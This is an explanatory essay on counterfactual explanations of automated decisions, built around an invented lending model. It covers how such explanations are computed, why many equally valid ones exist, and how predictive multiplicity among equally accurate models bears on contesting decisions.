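# Many valid counterfactual explanations for one decision, and what that means for contesting AI decisions

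## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it is asked to do

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for an automated decision to change. The stock example is a bank telling a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who give this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations provide such statements to anyone subject to an automated decision. According to Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, this has since become the standard approach in machine learning to helping people understand decisions about them. But for almost any decision, many such statements are true at once, which is a serious problem for someone trying to show that the decision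 was wrong, though it matters little to someone who only wants a hint for next time.

### How an automated decision comes about

Lenders, employers, insurers and welfare offices use software to make decisions about people. The organisation that uses the software and is responsible for the result is the decision maker, and the person it decides about is the decision subject. The decision maker usually cannot observe what it wants to know, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. It relies instead on features, which are pieces of information it can record, such as income or existing debt, that tend to correlate with repayment. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that features are only proxies, because a young person with a high salary and little debt may still default after losing a job.

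A model turns the features into a single number, the score, and the decision maker compares the score with a threshold. The chapter *Classification*, from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains why so many systems work this way. If the score is the probability of repayment given the features, then the rule with the lowest expected cost is generally a threshold on that score. The threshold is one half if lending to a defaulter costs as much as turning away a good borrower, and higher if it costs more. Someone at the lender therefore has to decide which mistakes to risk when setting the threshold.

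The score can come from several sources. Sometimes officials write the rules and programmers turn them into code. Sometimes a learning algorithm imitates past human judgements, such as the marks teachers gave to essays. In lending, the algorithm usually takes the records of earlier borrowers, with their features and whether they repaid, and adjusts the score until it fits those records well.

An invented lender will serve as the running example. Its Model A approves a loan when

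income − debt + 5 × years in the job ≥ 40,

with money counted in thousands. An applicant earns 40, owes 20 and has been in her job for 2 years. Her score is 40 − 20 + 10 = 30, ten points short, and the lender refuses her. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, which for Model A means every combination that scores exactly 40. An income of 50 with her present debt and job lies on it. So does an income of 30 with the same debt and six years in the job.

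Model A needs no special explanation because anyone can read it. For every applicant, one more year in the job counts as much as 5,000 of extra income. Some real scores are almost as easy to read. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* recounts that SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, used to work with 250 criteria and that critics had long called its methods opaque. In March 2026, SCHUFA switched to a new score, which it describes as running from 100 to 999 points and based on twelve criteria. People can calculate the score from their own data, which SCHUFA attributes to using fewer criteria and simplifying how they count.

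Most models that learn from large amounts of data provide nothing like this. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the first-year grades of law students from three features (race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score), and even this small network had 941 adjustable weights. The large networks of the time had more than ten million. Neural networks are also harder to explain because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, whereas in Model A income counts the same whatever the other features are. The effect of income can therefore differ between applicants, and for one applicant it can differ at each level of income. Even a complete list of the weights would not help the applicant.

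One way round this is to fit a simple formula that imitates the complex model for cases close to one person's. Wachter and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with a wavy curve of a single variable. The straight line that best imitates the curve slopes upward or downward depending on how wide a range around the person it is fitted to, so the person could be told either that raising the value helps or that it hurts. In their example, someone wants a score of −10. The line that fits most closely at that person's position reaches −10 at a value of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5.

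### The proposal of 2017

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a case that would change the decision, without describing the inside of the model. Let x be the features of a case and f(x) the model's decision. A valid counterfactual is a changed input x′ that receives the other decision, and the explanation lists the features in which x and x′ differ. For the applicant, x is (40, 20, 2). One valid x′ is (50, 20, 2), which gives the explanation "With an income of 50,000, you would have got the loan." Wachter and colleagues add that an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. They take the idea from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analysed "if" sentences by asking what holds in the closest possible world where the "if" part is true. They also give a formula for finding such an x′, which balances keeping the change small against getting the desired output.

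A counterfactual explanation describes the model and makes no claim about the world. Wachter and colleagues base it on an account of belief in which q explains why someone believes p if that person would stop believing p were q false. This holds even when the belief is silly. If somebody trusts a colleague for being a Capricorn, they would not have trusted that colleague with a different birthday. In the same way, a higher income gets the applicant past Model A whether or not better-paid people are better at repaying.

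The other is the phrase "with everything else held fixed", a condition that may not hold in practice. Suppose the applicant raises her income to 50 by moving to a new employer. Her years in the job drop to zero, her score is 50 − 20 + 0 = 30, and the lender refuses her again, even though the explanation was true. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a change of career can undermine advice in this way. They argue that an accurate causal model of how incomes, jobs and debts affect one another would be very hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and that explanations can be useful without one.

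The proposal became popular for practical reasons. The original 2017 method is fast. *CEL* (2026) compares 14 methods for generating counterfactuals on 18 datasets, and reports computing times from under a second for the 2017 method to more than 470 seconds for the slowest. The approach also works, in principle, for any model that accepts an altered application and returns a decision, so a lender can explain a neural network without understanding it or publishing a formula it considers a trade secret. This was attractive in 2017, shortly before the European Union's new data protection law took effect, when lawyers were arguing over whether that law gave people a right to an explanation.

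People can also follow the basic form of a counterfactual explanation without training. Dandl and Molnar begin a textbook chapter with an everyday example: had I not sipped the hot coffee, I would not have burned my tongue. Huang and Grote cite psychological research that found people begin to reason this way about the past somewhere between the ages of five and twelve. They contrast counterfactual explanations with explanations in the form of summary statistics, which are harder to follow.

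Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations, call them a minimal form of explanation. They say counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to understand how a system works, and do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. They still expected counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future.

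### Three uses of an explanation

People can react to the same counterfactual explanation in quite different ways. In an example from teaching slides by SLDS LMU, the statistical learning group at LMU Munich, a loan applicant learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been a year older and had asked for a larger sum, $12,000. One reader decides to apply again next year for the higher amount. Another is outraged that age matters at all. A third suspects a bug, since asking for more money should not make approval more likely.

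The first of these readers wants recourse, meaning what a person can do to obtain a better decision in future, taking the present one as correct. For the applicant facing Model A, recourse might mean paying off 10,000 of debt or staying put for two more years. Huang and Grote describe the setting as cooperative, because the decision subject accepts that the refusal was correct and trusts that the advice matches how the model works. Freiesleben and colleagues add that good recourse changes the facts as well as the decision, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. Advice that only raises her score above the threshold would leave the lender with a bad loan and her with a debt she cannot repay.

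Contesting means demanding that a past decision be reviewed or reversed because it was wrong or improper. The decision subject already suspects an error. Suppose the applicant paid off half her debt last month and the lender's record is out of date. Her true debt is 10, her true score is 40, and she should have had the loan. If the lender tells her that a debt of 10 would have been enough, she can see that something is wrong. The lender could just as truthfully tell her that an income of 50 would have been enough, but then she would learn nothing about the mistake and might start looking for a better-paid job. Huang and Grote call this relationship adversarial because the lender may not want her to find the mistake.

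Automation can make objecting even harder, because people can only supply information that the software has a field for. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a system that assessed how much home care ill people should get from the state. One field was for foot problems, and the assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee. A counterfactual that varies only the recorded features could not have revealed the missing foot.

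The remaining use is to check whether a system reasons acceptably. An auditor, a regulator or the system's own developer may ask for an explanation even when the decision doesn't seem wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a program that marks essays by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary. Its marks may match those of human markers most of the time, since good writers tend to know more words, even though it doesn't check whether an essay is coherent or true. This is misaligned reasoning, which means that a system reaches its output on grounds its developers or users would reject, whether or not the output looks right. Model A raises a similar question because older people have had more time to build up years in a job. Someone checking the model would want to know whether the lender is content to put young applicants at a disadvantage.

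An explanation used for recourse only has to give advice that works next time, but someone checking a decision for bad reasons needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what actually drove the output. A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out the ground that an auditor would most want to know about. This check also differs from what Huang and Grote call justification, which concerns whether an organisation should be using a model on a whole population. Experts can judge that by the model's overall track record, on which the essay marker might pass, and the burden of proof lies with the developer and the decision maker.

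### Many true explanations, many good models

The applicant was ten points short and could have gained them in many ways. An income of 50 would have been enough, as would a debt of 10, four years in the job, or an income of 45 together with a debt of 15. Each of these is a valid counterfactual, and nothing in Model A singles one out as the reason for the refusal. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing, although here all the accounts are true. Wachter and colleagues recognized from the start that a decision can have many counterfactuals, and treated this mainly as an advantage. They recommended giving people a varied set so that at least one would be useful to them. This is sensible for recourse, where more options are generally better, but it leaves open who picks the set and whether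 they have any reason to include the counterfactual about debt.

A model with different weights from Model A's might have predicted repayment equally well on the lender's past records. Researchers call the collection of all such models the Rashomon set. Some of these models may approve this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it a ground for overturning a decision when equally well-supported models give conflicting decisions about the same person.

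A change of model can alter a person's credit rating even when nothing in that person's life has changed. After SCHUFA introduced its new score, the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had dropped from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", though by their own account neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. The complaints do not show whether the old and new scores were equally accurate, and greater accuracy would be a good reason to lower some people's ratings. If two models predict equally well, the lender cannot give that reason. A counterfactual computed from Model A does not help the applicant here either, because it assumes the use of Model A.

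## How counterfactuals are found, and why there are many for one model

Suppose the lender keeps Model A and wants to tell the applicant what would have changed Model A's decision. The lender's software has to find a changed version of the application that Model A approves. Endlessly many versions qualify, so the software also needs a rule for choosing among them.

### The search

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with much the same procedure that trains a model, except that the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the application. Write s(x′) for the score of a changed application x′, t for the score it needs, and d(x, x′) for its distance from the real application x. The algorithm looks for the x′ that makes

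λ × (s(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The squared part penalises an application for missing the target score, and the distance part penalises it for departing from the real one. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts.

For the applicant, the target t is 40 and her present score is 30. Suppose each extra year in the job raises her score by five points and adds 0.5 to the distance, while gaining five points through income or debt adds more. With λ at 0.01, the smallest total comes from adding one year. Her score then reaches only 35, because closing the rest of the gap would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. With λ at 1, the smallest total comes from adding 1.99 years, which brings her score to 39.95. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ in steps and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

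The search begins at a random x′ and adjusts it step by step to reduce the loss. With a neural network, it can get stuck in a local minimum that is not the lowest one, so they run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result. They add that the other results can serve as a varied set of explanations. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), later methods also usually return a counterfactual that works, without guaranteeing that it is the closest one.

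### What counts as close

Income comes in thousands and time in the job comes in single years, so the software cannot simply add up the differences. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and then add:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

The MAD of income is the median gap between each person's income and the median income. If five borrowers earn 24, 32, 40, 48 and 90, the median is 40, the gaps are 16, 8, 0, 8 and 50, and the MAD is 8. It would still be 8 if the top earner made 900. Because each feature's change is divided by its MAD, a counterfactual can change a feature a lot and still count as close if that feature varies a lot between people.

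Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, keeps explanations short. With Model A, the smallest total change that gains ten points is then a change to one feature. Squared differences would favour spreading the change across several features, and the applicant would be told that she needed about 3,400 more in income, 1,300 less debt and one more year in the job.

Suppose the MADs in the lender's records are 8 for income, 5 for debt and 2 for years in the job. Another programmer might divide by the range instead (the highest value on record minus the lowest), which is 100 for income, 50 for debt and 10 for years in the job. All four changes below bring the applicant to exactly 40.

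| Change | Features changed | Distance using MADs | Distance using ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Debt −10 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Years +2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Income +5, debt −5 | 2 | 1.625 | 0.15 |

The closest counterfactual is two more years in the job when changes are scaled by MADs, but a higher income when they are scaled by ranges. This is because one year is as large a change as 4,000 of income under the MADs, and as large as 10,000 under the ranges. Model A gives five points for either one more year or 5,000 more income, so the extra year is the smaller change under the MADs and the larger one under the ranges.

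Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make this point with two competing lenders. A year on the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's, so the two may explain the same refusal differently. Barocas and colleagues object that neither figure reflects how much money, effort or time the change would require from the applicant. That would be a better measure, but it differs from person to person and the lender doesn't know it.

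The effect is just as visible in a trained network. Wachter and colleagues' network predicted above-average results for a law student with an average grade of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. They asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. With squared differences and no scaling, the answer was a grade of −1.6, which is impossible, and an exam score of 45.9. After they scaled each feature by its spread, the answer was a grade of 3.5 and a score of 33.1. With the MAD formula, the grade stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4. Under every distance, the counterfactuals for both Black students among their five examples changed the student's race to white.

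Barocas and colleagues reported in 2019 that researchers had mostly settled on the median absolute deviation (MAD). Recent papers vary more in how they judge the closeness of a method's counterfactuals. *CEL* uses straight-line distance, while *FlowCF* (2026) scales numerical features by their standard deviation and averages the absolute differences.

### How fast the number grows

Counting counterfactuals isn't useful for numerical features. When an income of 50 or more would flip the decision, for example, every income in that range is a counterfactual. Counting makes sense for yes/no features if only minimal counterfactuals are included. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the usual definition, in which a set of features is minimal if changing them can flip the decision while all other features stay the same, and changing only some of them cannot.

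A lender might check applicants against a list of equally weighted criteria. An applicant who fails ten of them and needed to pass at least five more could have been approved by passing any five of the ten. That gives 252 minimal counterfactuals, the number of ways to choose five things from ten. If she fails twenty and needs ten more, there are 184,756. These all change the same number of features, so counting changes cannot narrow them down. The software needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first one it finds. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call any such rule arbitrary and treat frequent ties as a sign that the criterion is too blunt.

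Not every model produces so many minimal answers. A decision tree is a branching series of questions with a decision at the end of each branch. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, for trees built from yes/no questions, the time a computer needs to list all the minimal answers stays manageable as the tree grows. Each branch that ends in approval contributes at most one minimal answer, so a small tree can have only a few. But a tree that reproduced the rule about ten criteria would need at least 252 approving branches.

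### Other grounds for preferring one counterfactual

Distance is one of several criteria for choosing a counterfactual, and the others can lead to a different choice. Many methods are designed to change few features, on the grounds that people find short explanations easier to follow. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a 25-year-old who earns €25,000. The counterfactual with the fewest changes alters only the age, to 70. Another, which is closer when the features are scaled, raises income by €40,000 and age by ten years. The first is easier to read, but the person would have to wait 45 years to meet it. Preferring it means valuing brevity over the effort or time that the change would take.

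Plausibility requires the changed application to look like a real one. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) gives the example of advice to wait 200 years for a loan, which this criterion should rule out. In practice, programs measure plausibility by closeness to the training data, which makes past applicants the standard for what is realistic. An applicant whose circumstances differ from theirs will get fewer suggestions, even if she could qualify in an unusual way.

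A counterfactual is actionable if it changes nothing the person cannot change, such as race or age. Actionable counterfactuals suit recourse, but someone has to decide which features count as unchangeable, and leaving those features out can hide what a person contesting the decision most needs to see. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around what is easy to change may conceal that a decision largely depended on race, and may persuade people that the outcome was within their control.

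Causal consistency excludes combinations of changes that could not happen together. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a person who gains a higher degree and gets younger, and they filter out such results after generating them. The filter's reliability depends on the causal claims used to build it. Wachter and colleagues point out that a person checking her file for mistakes has no use for causal consistency, because errors in a record can reasonably be treated as independent. For example, mistyping her debt does not change her recorded income.

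These criteria also conflict with each other. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight methods on 140 datasets and reports that making counterfactuals more plausible often makes them less varied, especially when features are closely related. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) says there are no clear guidelines on which measure to use beyond checking validity. Researchers who introduce a method generally show that it outperforms earlier ones on measures they chose.

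*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) sets out nine formal requirements for a good explanation and proves that no method can meet certain combinations of them. For example, no method can always return an answer, use only facts about the person as she is, and ensure that any change to those facts would change the decision. In Model A, the applicant's income of 40 fails the last requirement because the lender would also have refused her at 30, and every other fact or group of facts about her fails in the same way. A method must therefore return nothing for her or give up one of the other two requirements. The paper also identifies five types of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same type, so disagreements between those methods mostly do not come from answering different questions.

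The standard measures of counterfactual quality may not track what people find helpful. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as understandability and plausibility. They compared the ratings with seven common measures, including distance and the number of changed features. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining several measures did not reliably predict the ratings any better. With at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed moderate ones. The participants also had no stake in the cases, and a rejected applicant might care more about the size of a change.

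### Giving people several at once

If no criterion picks out the right counterfactual, the software can offer several and let the applicant choose. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), by Chris Russell, one of the three proposers of 2017, introduced the first concrete method for doing so, for models that add up weighted features as Model A does. Mothilal and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with a program called DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k together. It minimises

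average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K).

The miss drops to zero once an application is safely over the threshold. The original squared penalty also punished overshooting, which makes no sense when the applicant only has to pass. K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and its entries are

K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j)).

Two identical counterfactuals have distance 0 and an entry of 1 in the table K, and the entry shrinks as the distance grows. The determinant, det(K), summarizes the table in one number. For two counterfactuals, it is 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they become more different.

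For numerical features, Mothilal and colleagues divide each difference by the MAD and average over the features. On that measure, "an income of 50" and "an income of 51" are 0.04 apart and have a diversity of 0.08. "An income of 50" and "four years in the job" are 0.75 apart and have a diversity of 0.67, so DiCE would favor the second pair. The diversity formula also has the problem of scale, because it uses the same kind of distance. Categorical features make this worse. DiCE counts any change of category as 1, so a new degree is as large a step as a new occupation. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that a degree is much harder to obtain, and would ideally let users set the weights.

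Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit, peer-to-peer loans and bail, with weights of λ₁ = 0.5 on closeness to the original case and λ₂ = 1 on diversity. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid. With ten requested at a time on the loan data, the numerical features were up to eleven times as diverse as with simpler methods, but the counterfactuals were further from the original cases. In one set of counterfactuals for a defendant, the model would have favoured bail if the charge had been a misdemeanour, or if the defendant had been white. The researchers expect users to mark such features as fixed, though they note that the result also raises the question of racial bias in the model.

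Stefanowski describes another approach, which collects the results of several methods and discards any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If too many remain, the program picks the one nearest to an imaginary counterfactual with the best value on every criterion. The user doesn't have to choose, but somebody must again decide how much a difference on one criterion counts relative to a difference on another.

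Lenders also have a reason to keep the set small. Barocas and colleagues warn that enough varied counterfactuals will reveal the model. Three are enough for Model A. Suppose the applicant knows that the model adds up weighted features, and learns that an income of 50,000, a debt of 10,000 or four years in the job would each have been just enough. She can work out that 10,000 of income counts as much as 10,000 of debt or two years in the job, and so recover the whole rule.

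### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations that single out a few features. One is that features can be scaled by the training data, and another is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" might mean changing employers, working longer hours or asking for a raise, and these affect the other features differently. Moving to a new employer would undo the applicant's gain, while waiting for a raise would raise her score in two ways. If she gets 5,000 more after a year, her score is 45 − 20 + 15 = 40, so she needs only half the increase given in the explanation.

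Barocas and colleagues also criticise the assumption that a loan can be considered apart from the rest of someone's life. A person who needs a job with better health insurance will not stay in her current one to improve a credit score. A short explanation can also lead people into mistakes because it leaves features out. If the lender mentions only income and debt, the applicant cannot know that changing employers will count against her. A lender could give better advice if it knew about her health, her family and her plans, but they consider it a privacy disaster to let lenders gather all that.

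The remaining assumption is that the model stays the same, that going further in a helpful direction never hurts the applicant, and that there are only two possible decisions. But lenders retrain their models regularly. A model might also learn that people with two to four years in a job are good borrowers and those with five or more are not, in which case someone who stays in a job much longer than advised ends up worse off. Lenders also set an interest rate when they approve a loan. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out that a cheaper one was possible, or that getting it would have required different changes.

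### How far the methods disagree

Brughmans and colleagues measured how much explanations depend on the choice of method. They took 40 datasets and trained two models on each, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For 200 cases per dataset, they ran ten counterfactual methods and two methods of other kinds, SHAP and Anchors. SHAP credits each feature with a share of the score, and Anchors looks for a rule that is enough to keep the decision as it is. This produced 192,000 explanations.

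One of the cases is a 26-year-old widow who works in local government, for whom the model predicted an income below $50,000. One method found no counterfactual. Two others changed only her capital gains, to $8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains further and changed her age to 50. Another method turned her into a 44-year-old self-employed man with a doctorate, and another changed her race, marital status and country of origin, and her age to 17. Together, the methods changed 13 of the 14 features.

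To see how easily an explanation can omit a given feature, Brughmans and colleagues counted the features left out by at least one of the ten counterfactual methods. Averaged over all the datasets, this was 99.6% of features, so a case almost never had a feature that appeared in all of its explanations. The percentage is less striking than it sounds, because the method with the shortest explanations changes only about 16% of the features and so leaves out 84% by itself. The count also includes features that the model hardly uses, and it treats each feature separately, though omitting two at once could be harder.

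Getting a particular feature into an explanation was harder. On average, 62.1% of features appeared in at least one counterfactual for the random forest, and 63.3% for the neural network. The average varied far more between datasets, from about 20% to 100%, and Brughmans and colleagues could not link this variation to the number of features or to how well the model predicted. For the random forest, methods that aim for plausibility together covered 57.5% of the features, compared with 37.4% for methods that only try to stay close. Brughmans and colleagues attribute this gap to the longer explanations that the plausibility methods produce, one of which changes about 74% of all features. There were also six plausibility methods and only four in the other group, which by itself would increase the plausibility group's coverage.

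Explanations would still vary if everyone agreed on one method. Hinns and colleagues, who include Martens from the earlier study, examined a version of DiCE that copies values from other people's records into the application. It tries one feature, then more, and returns the first combination that changes the decision. They varied the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance choices, using 50 for the model and 50 for the search. For each seed, they ran the program once with all features and once with the sensitive ones locked. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, locking features made explanations shorter on average, although it removes options and so should make them longer. This happened because the program stops at the first answer it finds, and the quality of that answer depends on luck. Switching to a different version of DiCE changed the results even more than switching seeds.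 If a lender publishes its method and seed, others can reproduce its explanation, but they cannot tell how many other seeds the lender tried first.

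## Why equally accurate models disagree about the same person

All the counterfactuals so far come from Model A, but the lender could easily have ended up with a different model. Many different models often predict about equally well, which Breiman (2001) called the "Rashomon effect". In this older use of the term, the conflicting accounts come from different models, not from different explanations of one model.

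In Breiman's simplest example, a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of them usually give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such formulas. Between them they use 14 variables, and only one variable appears in more than one formula, so which variables appear to matter depends on the formula.

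*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates Breiman's argument against statisticians who treat a well-fitting formula as a description of how nature produced the data. If many formulas fit equally well, those statisticians cannot tell which one generated the data. A lender may not mind this as long as its predictions are good, but it matters a great deal to an applicant, because two such formulas can reach different decisions about her.

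### Which models count as equally good

Researchers usually define the Rashomon set by performance. Let L(h) be the error of a model h on the past records, h₀ the best model found, and ε a tolerance. The Rashomon set contains every model h for which

L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε.

If the lender's best model misjudges 20% of past borrowers and ε is one percentage point, every model that misjudges at most 21% belongs to the set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends setting ε above zero, because a model that does slightly worse on past borrowers may do better on new applicants.

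Someone also has to decide which kinds of model to consider. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) considers variations on a single model, while *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) allows different kinds of model in one set. Both look for advice that would work under every model in the set. *The Many Faces of Multiplicity in ML* (Ganesh and Watson-Daniels) lists a still looser definition, which admits any model whose error is below a fixed level.

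Freiesleben and colleagues prefer to define the set by how the models were produced. They put two models in the same set if the same selection process produced both, from the same data and to the same standard of performance, and the models differ only in choices made during that process. Some of these choices are intentional, such as picking a kind of model that suits the problem. Others follow convention, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), or are arbitrary, such as the random seed.

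A model can fit the records well and still conflict with what the lender knows about credit. Models built by the same process reflect the same background knowledge and perform equally well, so there is no better reason to trust one than another. However, someone has to define that process, and a lender that defines it narrowly, by fixing the kind of model and every setting, will find few alternatives to its own model.

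### Where the alternatives come from

Chance alone can produce many models. Training a neural network starts from random weights. Breiman trained the same small network 100 times on the same data from different starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

Small changes in the data can also produce a different model with similar accuracy. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the records before building a decision tree, the new tree could look quite different and have almost the same error. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) keeps the same people but varies their outcomes, treating the recorded outcomes as one draw among many. A borrower with a 70% chance of repaying appears in the records as having either repaid or defaulted. If a few borrowers had had the opposite outcome, the lender would have had an equally plausible set of records and a different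 model.

Developers add more variation when they choose the features, the kind of model and its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how heavily to penalise large weights). Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe each such choice as a fork that may lead to another equally accurate model. The forks are endless in theory, though time and money limit how many a developer can explore. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, so developers cannot eliminate it by being more careful.

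### Three models and one applicant

Suppose two other models fit the lender's records exactly as well as Model A. All three approve a loan at a score of 40 or more.

| Model | Score | The applicant's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | income − debt + 5 × years in the job | 30 | refuse |
| B | income − 1.5 × debt + 8 × years in the job | 26 | refuse |
| C | 1.2 × income − 0.5 × debt + 2 × years in the job | 42 | approve |

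Model C puts more weight on income and less on debt and time in the job, which helps someone who earns 40,000 but has been in her job for only two years.

Models can be equally accurate and still disagree because they make their mistakes about different people. Say Models A and C each misjudge 200 of 1,000 past borrowers, and 150 of these are the same people. Each model then misjudges 50 people whom the other gets right, so the two disagree about 100 people, although both are 80% accurate. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. Marx and colleagues use this to prove that switching from the best model to another in the Rashomon set changes at most a share 2L(h₀) + ε of decisions, which is 41% when the best model's error L(h₀) is 20% and the tolerance ε is one percentage point.

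The limit on disagreement shrinks as the best model improves, and Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor. But they note that real models are still far from that point, and that developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to random choices in training and so may disagree more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports the opposite for medical tasks, where higher-capacity models were more accurate and disagreed less. The effect of complexity therefore seems to depend on whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the added sensitivity. In lending, considerable error will remain even with better models, because features are only proxies for repayment.

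Models A and B both refuse the applicant, but for different reasons. She would have needed an income of 50,000 under Model A and 54,000 under Model B. Black and colleagues call this procedural multiplicity, meaning that equally accurate models differ in how they reach their predictions, whether or not the predictions differ. They cite two credit models that made the same prediction for every person in the data, although the explanation for one pointed to gender and the explanation for the other pointed to income and tax payments.

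Two models can agree on every real applicant but differ on combinations of features that no applicant has. A counterfactual explanation describes an invented applicant with such a combination. A lender can therefore replace one model with the other and change the explanations without changing any past decision.

Models that give the same yes-or-no answers can also differ in the risk they estimate for a person. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) construct two models that give the same answer for everyone in a small artificial dataset, yet one puts one person's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40%. If a lender used the estimated risk to set interest rates, that person would pay more under the second model.

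### How often it happens

Marx and colleagues introduced two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one model in the Rashomon set would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the decision maker switched to another model in the set. Suppose that among 100 applicants, Model B reverses ten of Model A's decisions and Model C reverses twelve others. For this set of three models, ambiguity is 22% and discrepancy is 12%.

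Marx and colleagues measure ambiguity exactly by computing, for each person, the most accurate linear model that gives that person the opposite prediction, then checking whether its error is within the tolerance. They used eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates in the United States, including one of 5,380 people from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues adapted the measures to risk estimates, counting a conflict when two estimates differ by at least 20 percentage points.

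| Prediction | Study | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, yes or no | Marx and colleagues | 44% | 17% |
| Risk of rearrest | Watson-Daniels and colleagues | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Risk of breast cancer | Watson-Daniels and colleagues | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Risk of apnoea | Watson-Daniels and colleagues | 95.8% | 1.2% |

The measures can differ widely, as they do in the apnoea figures. For nearly every patient, some good model gives a very different risk estimate, but switching to any one of these models would change the estimates for at most about one patient in eighty.

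High ambiguity therefore does not mean that an ordinary alternative model would probably reverse a given decision. Marx and colleagues also tried a method that takes less computation on the ProPublica data. They trained 1,100 models with a standard program, varying only the penalties on large weights, and found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. This method is closer to what Freiesleben and colleagues have in mind, since all the models come from one procedure, but the procedure varied so little that the 10% figure may be too low. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models can closely match the ambiguity of about two million decision trees if the developer varies all the important sources of disagreement, including the training data.

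The evidence on credit is less direct. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. They attribute much of this to multiplicity, assuming that the bureaus have similar information and could be similarly accurate. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports the Rashomon ratio for nine public credit datasets. This ratio is the share of candidate models that are good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. It ranged from 0.45 to 1, and on four of the datasets every candidate qualified. However, the ratio does not measure how often the qualifying models disagree.

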